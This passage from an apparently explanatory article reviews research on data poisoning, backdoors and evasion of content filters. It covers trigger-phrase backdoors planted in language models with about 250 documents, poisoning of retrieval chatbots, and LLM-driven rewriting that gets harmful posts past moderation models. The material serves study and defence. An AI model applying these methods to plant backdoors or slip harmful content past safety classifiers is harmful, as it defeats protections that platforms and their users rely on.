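maximise the average of L(θ(δ), x, y) over new, unaltered inputs x,

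where θ(δ) stands for the parameters that

minimise the sum of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the altered training examples.

The inner problem is a complete training run, and the poisoner has to predict its result. This is feasible for simple models. In their work on unlearnable data, Liu and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which a single optimised example significantly disrupted the training of a support vector machine, a classifier that draws one boundary between two classes. For a neural network, even one step along the gradient would require tracing the effect of every change through the whole of training, so poisoners rely on approximations.

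### A threshold that moves

Suppose a platform sets its filter's threshold midway between the average scores of the harmless and the harmful items in its training set. The harmless items average 2 and the harmful ones 8, so the threshold is 5. The filter blocks a post that scores 5.5.

Someone evading a content filter rewords a post until it scores 4.9, just below the blocking threshold of 5, and the filter lets it through. The threshold doesn't change, and the filter treats everyone else's posts as it did before.

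A poisoner changes the training data instead of the post. The training set contains 100 harmless items, and the poisoner adds 25 items that score 8 but are labeled "harmless", perhaps because the platform assumes that posts nobody reports are harmless. The harmless average rises to (100 × 2 + 25 × 8) / 125 = 3.2, and the threshold rises to (3.2 + 8) / 2 = 5.6. The unaltered post now gets through, and so does every other item that scores below 5.6, whoever uploads it.

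Poisoning can also lower the threshold. If the training set has 100 harmful items and the attacker adds 100 items that score 2 but are labeled "harmful", the harmful average falls to 5 and the threshold to 3.5. The filter now blocks harmless posts that score between 3.5 and 5, which is an availability attack if there are many of them.

In this filter, the threshold moves by 3 times the poisoned share of the class. The 25 items were a fifth of the "harmless" class, so they moved the threshold by 0.6. With 10,000 genuine harmless items, the attacker would have needed 2,500 poisoned ones for the same effect. Adding clean data weakens this kind of poisoning, but not every kind.

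Real training changes the scores as well as the threshold. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, analysed a two-class problem in which the attacker makes a feature unrelated to the class predictive in the training data. The boundary between the classes shifts to reflect that feature, which puts it in the wrong place for ordinary inputs because they lack the planted pattern. The strongest poisons add changes that differ greatly between classes and vary little within each class.

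### Access, traces and repair

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | The ability to submit an input. Knowledge of the model helps. | A way into the training data, the training process or the stored records. |
| **Timing** | After training, when the system is in use. | Before or during training, or when the system updates itself. |
| **Persistence** | The attacker has to disguise each new item. | The effect lasts until someone repairs the model or its records. |
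| **Who is affected** | People who see the item or depend on that decision. | Possibly every user, or only those whom the attacker has chosen. |
| **Traces** | The altered input. | The poisoned data and the altered model. |
| **Remedy** | Make the model or the processing before it more resistant. | Remove the poisoned data and retrain, or return to an earlier version. |

The two attacks leave different evidence, which matters most when someone complains. A platform that keeps its uploads may find the disguise by examining the picture. After poisoning, the post that got past the filter may be ordinary, and the evidence is somewhere in a training set of millions of items. If the operator finds the poisoned items, it can delete them, whereas deleting a disguised picture leaves the model's weakness in place for the next one.

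The evader also gets quicker feedback. A poisoner may wait months for the next training run and never learn whether it included the poisoned items.

### Indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to increase errors on all inputs. Targeted poisoning is meant to cause errors on particular inputs, such as a single post the attacker plans to make, without changing how the model handles other inputs. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to react to a trigger, a pattern the attacker chooses and can later add to any input.

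*Beyond Full Poisoning* (Zhe and Sakuma, 2025) compares how much of the training data poisoning attacks usually alter. Backdoor and targeted attacks typically need less than 10 per cent. Indiscriminate attacks, which aim to ruin a model's overall accuracy, can also work with part of the data if the attacker can add new examples or visibly change existing ones. Those that use only imperceptible changes have usually had to alter every training picture.

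A backdoor combines poisoning with something close to evasion, because the attacker tampers with the model's training and later shows the model an input containing a trigger. *FoggySight* (2020) describes a face-recognition experiment by Chen and colleagues, who altered a small number of training photographs so that the model associated a pattern with one person. They then turned the pattern into a physical pair of glasses that let the wearer impersonate that person. Chen and colleagues chose the pattern beforehand and trained the model to respond to it, whereas an evader would have had to calculate one to suit the finished model. In a moderation filter, the trigger might be a small symbol in the corner of a picture. The filter would work normally in tests, because the test pictures would not contain the symbol, but it would pass any banned picture that contained it.

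### How much poisoned data is enough

Until recently, researchers studying large language models assumed that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data, so larger models, which train on more text, would require more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

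With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with only 100 documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

The toy filter behaves differently because it learns an average, and every clean item moves that average back toward normal. A backdoor depends on a trigger that is practically absent from the clean text, so training on that text does little to counteract it. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples.

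They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They also reproduced it in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The backdoored model refused these requests unless the trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

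These results undermine the assumption that a very large training set is enough to protect a model from poisoning. However, they apply to text generators that learned fairly simple responses to a trigger. They do not show that 250 items would corrupt an image filter, let alone raise its error rate on ordinary uploads.

Getting poisoned data into a public collection can be cheap. *LAION-400M*, a widely used set of captioned pictures, is a list of web links, so the content at an address can change after the list is compiled and before a trainer downloads it. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), estimates that poisoning 0.01 per cent of the collection this way, or roughly 40,000 pictures, costs about $60. The survey also reports that, against chatbots that look up documents before answering, planting five malicious documents for each targeted question succeeded more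 than 90 per cent of the time. This attack involves no training, so removing the documents should end it.

### Pictures that spoil training

Unlearnable examples, the pictures that owners alter to spoil them for training, are a form of indiscriminate poisoning. The original method adds error-minimising noise. The owner trains a surrogate model and adjusts the pictures together, so that the loss on the altered pictures becomes as small as possible:

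minimise L(θ, x + δ, y) over both θ and δ.

The noise indicates the picture's label, which protects the picture by making it easier to classify. A network that trains on such pictures can reduce its loss almost to zero by using the noise, so little in its training pushes it to learn what a dog looks like. Liu and colleagues describe such noise as a hidden shortcut and note that simple linear models can often recognise it.

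Fowl and colleagues instead trained a model on clean pictures, fixed its parameters and altered each picture to increase the model's loss. Fixing the parameters reduced the nested problem to the evader's problem, which they solved with projected gradient descent. They then trained new networks on these adversarial examples with their correct labels, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on the clean pictures classified 94.56 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Random noise within the same limit of 8 in 255 reduced this to 90.52 per cent, and error-minimising noise reduced it to 19.85 per cent. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 6.25 per cent, below the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

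The poisoned network classified 99.99 per cent of the altered training pictures correctly, but only about 6 per cent of their clean originals. When the attack had pushed dogs towards "cat", the network learned to associate faint cat features with the label "dog", so it called real cats dogs in the test. Fowl and colleagues checked this explanation by relabelling the altered pictures with the wrong classes that the first model had assigned to them. Accuracy rose from 6.25 to 75.69 per cent, which supports the fragile-feature explanation by Ilyas and colleagues.

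On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the choice of wrong class mattered more. A model trained on unaltered photographs reached 66.56 per cent accuracy. Training on photographs altered only to increase the loss reduced accuracy to 36.63 per cent, and training on photographs altered to move each class towards one chosen wrong class reduced it to 1.45 per cent.

Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that ordinary adversarial examples, made with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, failed as poisons. Fowl and colleagues made effective poisons, but they used 250 steps and allowed for the random cropping and flipping that trainers apply to pictures. These differences may explain the disagreement, although Fowl and colleagues also report that many other attacks and settings worked.

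### Ways around unlearnable data

Accuracy fell to 6.25 per cent only when every training picture was poisoned. When Fowl and colleagues left 10 per cent of the pictures clean, accuracy recovered to 85.34 per cent. Training on the clean tenth alone gave 82.30 per cent, so the poisoned pictures added little but did not ruin the model. That may be good enough for an artist who wants to contribute nothing to a company's model, but it is no use to a saboteur.

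Zhe and Sakuma tried to make poisoning damaging even when only part of the training data is poisoned. They argue that earlier methods fail because the clean data teaches the model to do well on the kind of inputs where the poisoner wants it to do badly. They first trained a deliberately poor model by giving random wrong labels to the pictures they controlled. They then altered those pictures, with their correct labels, so that a model trained on a mixture of altered and clean pictures would end up with parameters close to those of the poor model. Training on this partly poisoned data reduced performance by more than 30 per cent. The poisoner still needs other data similar to the trainer's clean pictures.

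A trainer can also use adversarial training, in which the network learns from freshly altered versions of each picture and has to classify all of them correctly. Because the clean original differs from the poisoned picture by no more than the limit set for these alterations, the network learns to treat the two alike. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 83.01 per cent in experiments by Fowl and colleagues, while blurring and random noise hardly helped. However, it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. Yu and colleagues instead removed the noise before training by passing the pictures through a network that compresses and reconstructs them. Models trained on the cleaned CIFAR-10 pictures reached about 90 per cent accuracy.

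Some trainers avoid the shortcut unintentionally by using contrastive learning, in which a model first learns, without labels, to recognise different crops and colourings of the same picture. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, found that a model trained this way on the original unlearnable examples reached 89.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.3 per cent on clean data. The adversarial poisons of Fowl and colleagues were more effective, reducing accuracy to between 41 and 49 per cent.

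According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), much of the earlier research did not test another common practice, starting from a pretrained model. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that existing unlearnable examples lose their effect on such models and proposes a version designed to remain effective. In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed colours as well as pixel patterns. They report that their examples outperformed 12 earlier schemes against seven defences.

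Improvements like these have drawbacks. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, describe a trade-off between hiding the changes and damaging the model, and list the computation needed to make them among the main obstacles. The changes also cannot protect pictures that are already public. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) acknowledges that an owner cannot amend examples after releasing them, which leaves the trainer free to look for a countermeasure. A model adversarially trained on the paper's own examples still reached 74.5 per cent accuracy. The paper calls such a model largely unusable, but that depends on what the trainer wants it for.

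### Cloaked photographs

The same difficulty affects photo cloaking. The tools Fawkes, released in July 2020, and LowKey, released in January 2021, let people alter their photographs before posting them. If a company collects the altered photographs, its face recognition system should fail to identify the same person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) treats cloaking as poisoning, but cloaking also has much in common with evasion. In the paper's main experiments, a fixed encoder turned each photograph into an embedding, and the system matched a new photograph to the stored one with the nearest embedding. Cloaking therefore corrupted the stored records rather than the encoder. The cloaking tools also calculated their changes as an evader would, using surrogate encoders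 and relying on the changes to transfer to the system's own encoder.

The researchers used more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. They cloaked all the collected photographs of one celebrity, tested the system on uncloaked photographs of that person, and repeated this for 20 people. With an ordinary encoder, the system misidentified users cloaked by the tools in 55 to 77 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected users.

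However, a company can obtain the same cloaking tools. When the researchers used them to cloak public photographs and trained an encoder to represent cloaked and uncloaked pictures of a person similarly, cloaked users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. A separate detector identified cloaked photographs with 99.8 per cent precision and missed 0.2 per cent of them.

A company could also wait for a newer encoder that these tools don't mislead. The updated version of Fawkes misled the encoder it was designed for every time, but failed against MagFace, an encoder published in March 2021. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces. Switching tools did not restore people's privacy either. When half of a person's photographs carried the original Fawkes changes and half carried the updated ones, the encoder that the updated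 version was designed to mislead had an error rate of only 6 per cent.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explain this by the order in which people act. Someone who wears a disguise in front of a camera acts after the operator has chosen a system and can adapt to it, while someone who posts a cloaked photograph acts first, so the photograph has to mislead every system that anyone later applies to it. They acknowledge that CLIP is vulnerable to adversarial examples, so a new tool could be designed to mislead it, but that tool would not protect photographs already collected.

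Their tests may have made the company's task easier than in practice, because the photographs were curated and only one person at a time used cloaking. On the other hand, they assumed that every collected photograph of that person was cloaked. A single uncloaked one significantly weakened the protection, and most people already have some online. Cloaking may still hinder a company that uses an old encoder and has no clean photographs, but the person posting cannot know whether this is so. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that some people will post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

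### Face readers that update themselves

Faces change with age, beards and lighting, so some phones add new samples to the owner's stored template after a successful unlock. An impostor can use these updates to poison the template without tampering with the storage or the encoder.

Suppose a phone's simplified face reader places every face on a line and accepts any face within 4 units of a stored sample. The owner's sample is at 0 and the impostor's face is at 10. If the impostor can present a disguised face at 4, the reader accepts and stores it. A disguised face at 8 is then close enough to the new sample, and the reader stores that too. The impostor's own face is now only 2 units from a stored sample and unlocks the phone without a disguise. The owner's face still unlocks it, so the owner notices nothing.

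The first step is an evasion attack, since the disguised face has to pass the matching threshold, but the result is poisoning because the changed template remains after the disguise is removed. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) tested this on deep-learning face recognition systems in *Biometric Backdoors*. They assumed an attacker with physical access to the sensor and one photograph of the owner, but no access to the template. The attack succeeded in over 70 per cent of cases with fewer than ten samples when the attacker knew the encoder, and in about 15 per cent when the attacker had to rely on surrogate encoders.

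They also proposed a detector that tracks how the embedding moves. Genuine changes tend to move it in various directions, while an impostor's samples keep moving it towards the same face. The detector caught over 99 per cent of attacks after two samples. When it was set so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, both rates were between 7 and 14 per cent. Alternatively, a biometric reader can require a PIN or password before each update, but this is less convenient.

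### Two names in the EU AI Act

European law also distinguishes the two kinds of attack. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* page separately lists data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, and "adversarial examples or model evasion" among the threats that technical measures must address where appropriate. Developers of systems that continue to learn in use must also reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs. A filter that retrains on its own past decisions could create this feedback loop even without an attacker.

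The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation available on EUR-Lex, postpones these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some kinds of biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

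Even then, Article 15 may not apply to most of the systems discussed here. The examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page exclude phone unlocking, login checks, age estimation and content moderation from the high-risk biometric uses. The high-risk examples do include a system that someone may want to evade, which compares faces from stadium cameras with a database of offenders without the visitors' active involvement.

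## Laboratory experiments on image and text moderation

Researchers can measure how much a disguise helps by testing a filter on the same harmful items, first plain and then disguised, with nothing else changed. An experiment without the plain items can show that a filter misses disguised material, but not how many of those misses the disguise caused.

### Tiny changes to explicit pictures

Bethany, Seong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Targeted Obfuscation of Adversarial Unsafe Images*, tested four commercial nudity detectors and one open-source model on 50 sexually explicit pictures. They couldn't see inside the commercial services, so they calculated their changes to the pictures on a surrogate, a small network trained on everyday photographs. One attack searched at random for changes that misled the surrogate, altering each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. Another blurred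 the resulting pictures. A third, AutoAttack, used full knowledge of the surrogate and altered each pixel by up to 8 levels.

On average, the detectors caught 88 per cent of the plain pictures. They caught 44 per cent after the random search, 50 per cent after the search and blur, and 68 per cent after AutoAttack, an average of 54 per cent. In a conference presentation of this work, Bethany and colleagues put the drop at almost 40 per cent. This must be the relative fall, because the absolute fall is 34 percentage points.

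The attacks' effect varied widely between detectors. The random search cut the open-source model's detection rate from 84 to 6 per cent, while AutoAttack cut one commercial service's rate only from 90 to 88 per cent, a difference of a single picture. Blurring the altered pictures improved detection by two of the services, presumably by weakening the added pattern, but made detection by another much worse. The experiment didn't test pictures with only a blur or only random noise, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in detection came from aiming the changes at fooling a detector and how much from degrading the picture. The surrogate had not learned to recognise nudity, so an attacker with a more suitable one might do better.

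Bethany and colleagues built a defence, uGuard, that separates a picture into broad shapes and fine detail. They assumed that most adversarial changes are in the fine detail, so uGuard rebuilds that part from patterns learned from clean pictures. A classifier trained partly on adversarial examples then labels the rebuilt picture safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, uGuard blacks out the region responsible.

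AutoAttack cut an ordinary network's accuracy on explicit pictures from 93 per cent to zero, while uGuard's fell only from 90 to 84 per cent, although it had not been trained on that attack. But an attacker who knows about uGuard's rebuilding step could allow for it when calculating the changes to a picture. Bethany and colleagues leave attacks on this step to future work and claim protection only against known attacks.

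They also report that uGuard made 91 per cent of 1,020 unsafe web pictures safe to view. They ran this test only on pictures that the system had already detected as unsafe, so the figure measures how well it covers harmful regions, not how many harmful pictures it would miss.

### Changes that anyone can see

Real uploaders don't have to limit how much they change an image, so Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) created a test set of visibly altered ImageNet photographs for *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. The 22 kinds of alteration included overlaid patterns, warping, splicing and redrawing in another style, and they resembled disguises that people had used against Google's image filters.

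The researchers used photographs of everyday objects as a stand-in for banned content, and the models had to sort them into 16 broad groups, such as dogs or birds. The main test used three alterations that model developers may not train on. A model got credit for a photograph only if it classified all three altered versions correctly. This scoring rule simulates an uploader who tries three disguises and needs only one to work.

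The best models from five families, tested without any special training, included these three:

| Model | Plain photographs correct | All three altered versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Inception ResNet V2, an older image network | 97.0% | 8.4% |
| ViT-B8, a vision transformer | 99.1% | 61.9% |
| CLIP ViT L14, trained on pictures and captions | 88.0% | 55.5% |

The strict scoring explains part of the fall. The vision transformer correctly classified between 72 and 89 per cent of the photographs under each alteration alone, and the older network between 23 and 63 per cent. The comparison may also favour some designs, because the researchers set the strength of each alteration by finding what most damaged one network, instead of adapting the alterations to each model, as a determined attacker might.

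Larger models and larger training sets generally helped. Training on some of the visible alterations also helped, though each additional kind helped less. But adversarial training against tiny changes did not make models more robust to the visible ones. A platform that trains its filter to resist changes of up to 8 brightness levels may therefore be no better protected against someone who lays a coloured pattern over the picture.

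### Safety classifiers and models that read pictures

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested image safety classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures, which they labelled as safe or unsafe in 11 categories. They compared five conventional classifiers with three built on vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and answer in text. They then added random and adversarial changes to the pictures and measured how much of its accuracy each classifier kept.

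The vision-language classifiers withstood these changes better than the conventional ones, but white-box attacks still misled them. Classifiers trained from scratch, such as the nudity detector NudeNet, were the most vulnerable, while those that started from a pretrained model did better. Most classifiers were also easier to mislead with AI-generated pictures than with real ones when the same limit on changes applied to both. This is a growing problem for filters trained mainly on photographs, because AI-generated pictures are now easy to make.

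Some uploaders wouldn't need a disguise to get unsafe pictures past a classifier. Qu and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most unsafe pictures and raises few false alarms. The average was close to 0.8 out of 1 for sexual and shocking pictures, but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. The human annotators agreed only moderately on these categories, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

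Newer systems use vision-language models in several steps. *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sharpens the picture, enlarges regions that may matter, extracts any writing and compares descriptions of the picture with the platform's written rules. It reports accuracy up to 54.3 per cent better than earlier methods. The researchers added these steps because a vision-language model on its own often overlooked small details, missed implied meanings or refused to judge a sexual picture. The system is meant for complicated or suggestive pictures rather than for optimised pixel changes.

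Because these models can read text in pictures, an uploader may try to hide it from them. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,700 pictures containing harmful text that people could read, collecting 1,100 from the web and generating the rest. In some, the text was tiny, faint, partly covered or formed by the shapes of a landscape. In others, the text was easy to read but its meaning was harder to notice, for example because the text was spread over several parts of the picture or surrounded by harmless writing.

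Six models were asked to transcribe the text and then judge whether the picture was safe. GPT-5 judged 98.6 per cent of the pictures safe, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.5 per cent, and four open models between 87.7 and 91.9 per cent. The largest open model, with 235 billion parameters, did about as well as one with 8 billion.

The transcriptions help explain the failures. GPT-5 extracted the hidden words from only 0.3 per cent of the pictures in which a scene formed the text. Li and colleagues attribute this to image encoders that rely more on local texture than on overall shape. When the text was legible but camouflaged by its context, Gemini extracted the words from 64.2 per cent of the pictures but still judged 83.7 per cent of them safe. This extraction rate may be too high, because text counted as extracted if all its characters appeared anywhere in the model's answer, in any order.

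The main comparison did not include plain versions of the pictures, and the models might have passed some of the same words in plain print. These percentages are therefore not attack success rates.

Li and colleagues also tried two remedies. Giving the largest open model detailed instructions to inspect the picture step by step reduced its failure rate from 90.4 to 83.2 per cent, but raised its false alarm rate on harmless pictures from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent. Fine-tuning a smaller model on half the collection reduced its failure rate on the other half from 95.0 to 13.5 per cent, but raised its false alarm rate from 1.6 to 8.2 per cent.

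After fine-tuning, the model extracted only slightly more of the hidden text. Li and colleagues conclude that it had mostly learned what disguised pictures look like. Since both halves contained the same nine kinds of disguise, the test doesn't show whether the model would recognise a new kind.

### From misspellings to scattered words

Early experiments on text used very simple changes. According to *Captcha Attack* (Conti, Pajola and Tricomi, 2022), Gröndahl and colleagues misled Google's toxicity detector Perspective by adding typing errors and loving words to hateful comments (*All You Need is "Love"*, 2018). The loving words work like the ordinary words spammers add to their messages.

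Conti and colleagues put offensive phrases into pictures as captchas, the distorted words that websites use to tell people from programs. A moderation system typically extracts the writing from a picture before judging it, and the distortion disrupts the extraction. The evasion rate reached 100 per cent in most cases, although the researchers had not optimised the pictures against any model. Other researchers had shown years earlier that programs could solve text captchas, so the attack exploited text-extraction software that wasn't designed to read captchas. A detector that looked for unusual pictures recognised the captchas with an F1 score of just over 0.8.

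Changes to individual words and letters have since become less effective against the best models. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) tested three older attacks of this kind on thirteen moderation models and services. Between 8 and 10 per cent of the altered texts got past GPT-4o, and about a third got past Perspective. The GPT-4o figure overstates the attacks' effect, because the model missed up to 11 per cent of the sentences in some categories before they were altered.

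Yang and colleagues then scattered the words of a short harmful sentence through a favourable hotel or film review and made them stand out visually, for example by highlighting them. Readers notice the marked words and join them into a sentence, but most moderation models receive only a string of characters, in which those words are far apart and surrounded by praise.

In the main test, ten moderators caught between 45 and 100 per cent of the plain sentences, depending on the moderator and the category. After a single attempt at disguise, eight of them caught at most 6 per cent in any category, and the other two caught less than 17 per cent. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 89–100 per cent to 2–4 per cent. When the attacker could try up to three layouts, detection fell below 1 per cent.

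Much of this effect came from the harmless text. Harmful words inserted into a review without any visual cues got past Perspective about 70 per cent of the time, while the best layout with highlighting succeeded 99 per cent of the time. It is unclear why highlighting would affect a model that reads only characters, unless the formatting codes reach it as text. Adjusting the thresholds of the services that returned scores gave little protection, and strict settings made them much less accurate on ordinary text.

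### Rewriting until a post gets through

Users can revise a post after a platform blocks it. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on real platforms until users reported them. The posts included pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and advertisements that lure people to other sites. Many already contained disguises, such as characters replaced with others that sound alike.

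The researchers divided the posts into 229 groups with similar content and disguises. For each group, a language model rewrote all the posts using a shared strategy, and the moderator under test judged the results. The rewriting model also gave each post a readability score from 0 to 1, based on how recognisable the harmful intent remained. It then diagnosed what had gone wrong and proposed a new strategy, which replaced the old one only if the group's overall result improved. This continued for 12 rounds. A rewritten post counted as a success only if it passed the moderator and had a readability score of at least 0.5.

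Seven leading language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed an average of 38.4 per cent of the original posts. After the rewriting, 80.3 per cent got through in readable form, which means that at least about 68 per cent of the posts the models had originally caught got past them. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. Abusive posts were the hardest to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for pornographic ones.

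The moderators had instructions to show some leniency. For advertisements, they were to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient. This may have raised the number of misses, but the instructions were the same before and after rewriting, so they can't explain the increase by themselves. The 38.4 per cent is also not a normal miss rate, because Jian and colleagues selected posts that had already evaded a platform's moderation.

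The result depends strongly on which model does the rewriting. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator, the standard rewriting model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had a success rate of 73.0 per cent, while a smaller open model reached 39.9 per cent. Gemini had missed 37.1 per cent without any rewriting, so the smaller model added almost nothing. GPT-5.5 reached only 12.3 per cent, mainly because it refused most requests or produced harmless versions. The success rate therefore reflects how well the rewriting model performs and how often it complies, as well as how easily the moderator is evaded.

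Six versions of smaller open models did worse than the leading ones, letting through 91.2 per cent on average. Three of these versions had additional training on 5,000 real platform posts, which made one slightly more robust but did not help the other two. Jian and colleagues did not test harmless posts, so a moderator that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

### Checking that the meaning survives

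The experiments checked in different ways that people could still recognise the altered material:

| Experiment | Check on the altered material |
|---|---|
| Bethany and colleagues | Four of the researchers looked at every altered picture and agreed that all were still explicit. |
| Stimberg and colleagues | For each alteration, they looked at 50 examples and allowed at most 2 that they could not assign to the right group. |
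| Li and colleagues | Three annotators examined each picture, and the researchers kept it only if at least two agreed on clear content. |
| Yang and colleagues | In the main survey, 250 people looked for harmful content in reviews and typed the words they found. |
| Jian and colleagues | A language model scored every post, and people checked 438 of those that passed moderation. |

The survey by Yang and colleagues is the most informative check because participants typed their answers. Some said they had recognised everything but typed only one or two offensive words, while others said they had seen only part of the message but typed all of it. The researchers corrected these reports by hand and used only layouts in which at least 80 per cent of participants recognised the message. For the layout used in the single-attempt test, the figure was 92 per cent.

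The participants weren't simply guessing, since others who saw only harmless reviews raised false alarms about 3 per cent of the time. But the participants knew that they were looking for harmful content, and someone scrolling quickly through reviews might miss it. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025) avoided this problem in its experiment on pictures by not telling participants that any of them might contain camouflaged content.

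The automatic score in EvoHarmBench is much weaker evidence of readability, because it barely separated readable posts from unreadable ones. People found 84 per cent of the posts it accepted still harmful, compared with 77 per cent of those it rejected.

Jian and colleagues call their success rate a conservative lower bound, but this doesn't follow from their figures. If the human judgements apply equally to the seven leading models, about 67 per cent of all posts passed and remained clearly harmful. Counting posts that passed but scored too low on readability could raise this to 82 per cent at most. Even 67 per cent is far above the 38 per cent that the models missed before rewriting.

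### Are large models harder to deceive?

Newer models are more robust to the disguises that worked on older ones. The vision-language classifiers in UnsafeBench were less affected by small pixel changes than conventional classifiers were, and GPT-4o correctly classified most of the text that still evaded Perspective through letter and word changes.

But this advantage largely disappears when the disguise is visible and the text remains legible. Yang and colleagues made the closest comparison by running old and new text moderators on the same sentences. Scattering the words defeated GPT-4o about as thoroughly as it defeated Perspective. For hidden writing in pictures, the comparison with older systems is less clear. A conventional nudity detector isn't designed to read text, so it would probably miss the message even in plain print. A multimodal model that reads only some of the hidden messages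 could still be an improvement.

Unlike a tiny optimised change, a disguise that people can still read requires no gradient calculations and can exploit a general difference between how people and models read. An attacker can therefore reuse it in many posts, as the shared strategies in EvoHarmBench show.

The models in these experiments date from 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may read disguised text better. Li and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the moderators Yang and colleagues tested were older. A model given a screenshot of a review would at least see the highlighting that a text-only moderator misses.

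### One model is not a whole platform

These experiments mostly test one model or service at a time, while a platform can combine several. Jian and colleagues took posts rewritten to evade one leading model and tested them unchanged on another. Between 49 and 55 per cent got through in readable form, compared with 72 to 77 per cent against the original model. If a platform blocked every post that either model flagged, at most about half would get through. However, an attacker could optimise against both models, and two filters would normally also block more harmless posts.

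Account checks can limit how often someone tries to evade a filter. In EvoHarmBench, a group could contain 25 posts, so 12 rounds of rewriting could require about 300 submissions. An account that submitted 300 gambling advertisements would probably attract attention long before it finished. Yang and colleagues allowed only one or three attempts because repeated submissions may lead to restrictions or human review. But some posts also worked on a second model, so an attacker can test versions on another model and submit only the final one to the platform.

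Human moderators can recognise a disguise if they see it. Yang and colleagues note that platforms often send moderators the filter's low-confidence cases, so a disguised post that the filter confidently rates as safe may never reach them. Users can still report the post, as they did with those in EvoHarmBench, but only after they have seen it.

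## Experiments on filters that run on the user's own device

A platform can hide its filter's model, limit the number of attempts and send doubtful posts to a moderator. Much of this protection disappears when the filter runs on the user's own device, as many parental controls, nudity warnings and ad blockers do. White-box attacks become realistic because anyone with a copy of the software can extract the model, calculate its gradients and test disguises in private as often as they like. A publisher who wants to get a page past a parental control, for example, can install the same product and doesn't need access to the victim's device.

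*Robustness of on-device Models* (2021) reports successful attacks on the models in all ten Android apps tested, although the models misclassified only 23 per cent of the altered inputs. Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, examined 53 Android apps whose developers had adapted pretrained models. They identified the pretrained model each app was probably based on, built a similar one as a surrogate and successfully attacked 71.7 per cent of the apps. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) describes a more direct attack on iPhone apps that uses a trainable version of the app's own model.

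Who the attacker is depends on the filter. Someone who installs an ad blocker wants it to work, so the attacker is the publisher or advertiser, whereas a child may want a parental control on their own device to fail. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) distinguish antivirus programs and ad blockers, which protect the user, from scanners that search a device for illegal material, which act against the user.

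### Parental controls and nudity warnings

Adversarial examples matter only for some of the methods parental controls use. According to *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), web filters for children block pages by category or keyword, and search engines offer a "safe" mode. Altering the pictures on a page has no effect on a filter that only looks up the page's address in a list of adult sites. A keyword filter checks the page's text, so a misspelling or a look-alike letter may evade it.

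The software needs a model to judge pictures that are not on any list. *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (2024) describes one that Yahoo developed in 2016 by retraining a general image network to recognise pornography. The model returns a probability, and whoever builds it into a product must choose the threshold.

Abelson and colleagues consider machine learning the best method currently available for video. A simple video filter could score one frame per second and stop the film as soon as any frame reaches the threshold. If a disguise worked on 99 per cent of frames and its failures were independent, a ten-minute film, with 600 scored frames, would get through only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so failures would cluster and the film would get through more often. A filter that required several high-scoring frames before stopping the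 film would also be easier to evade.

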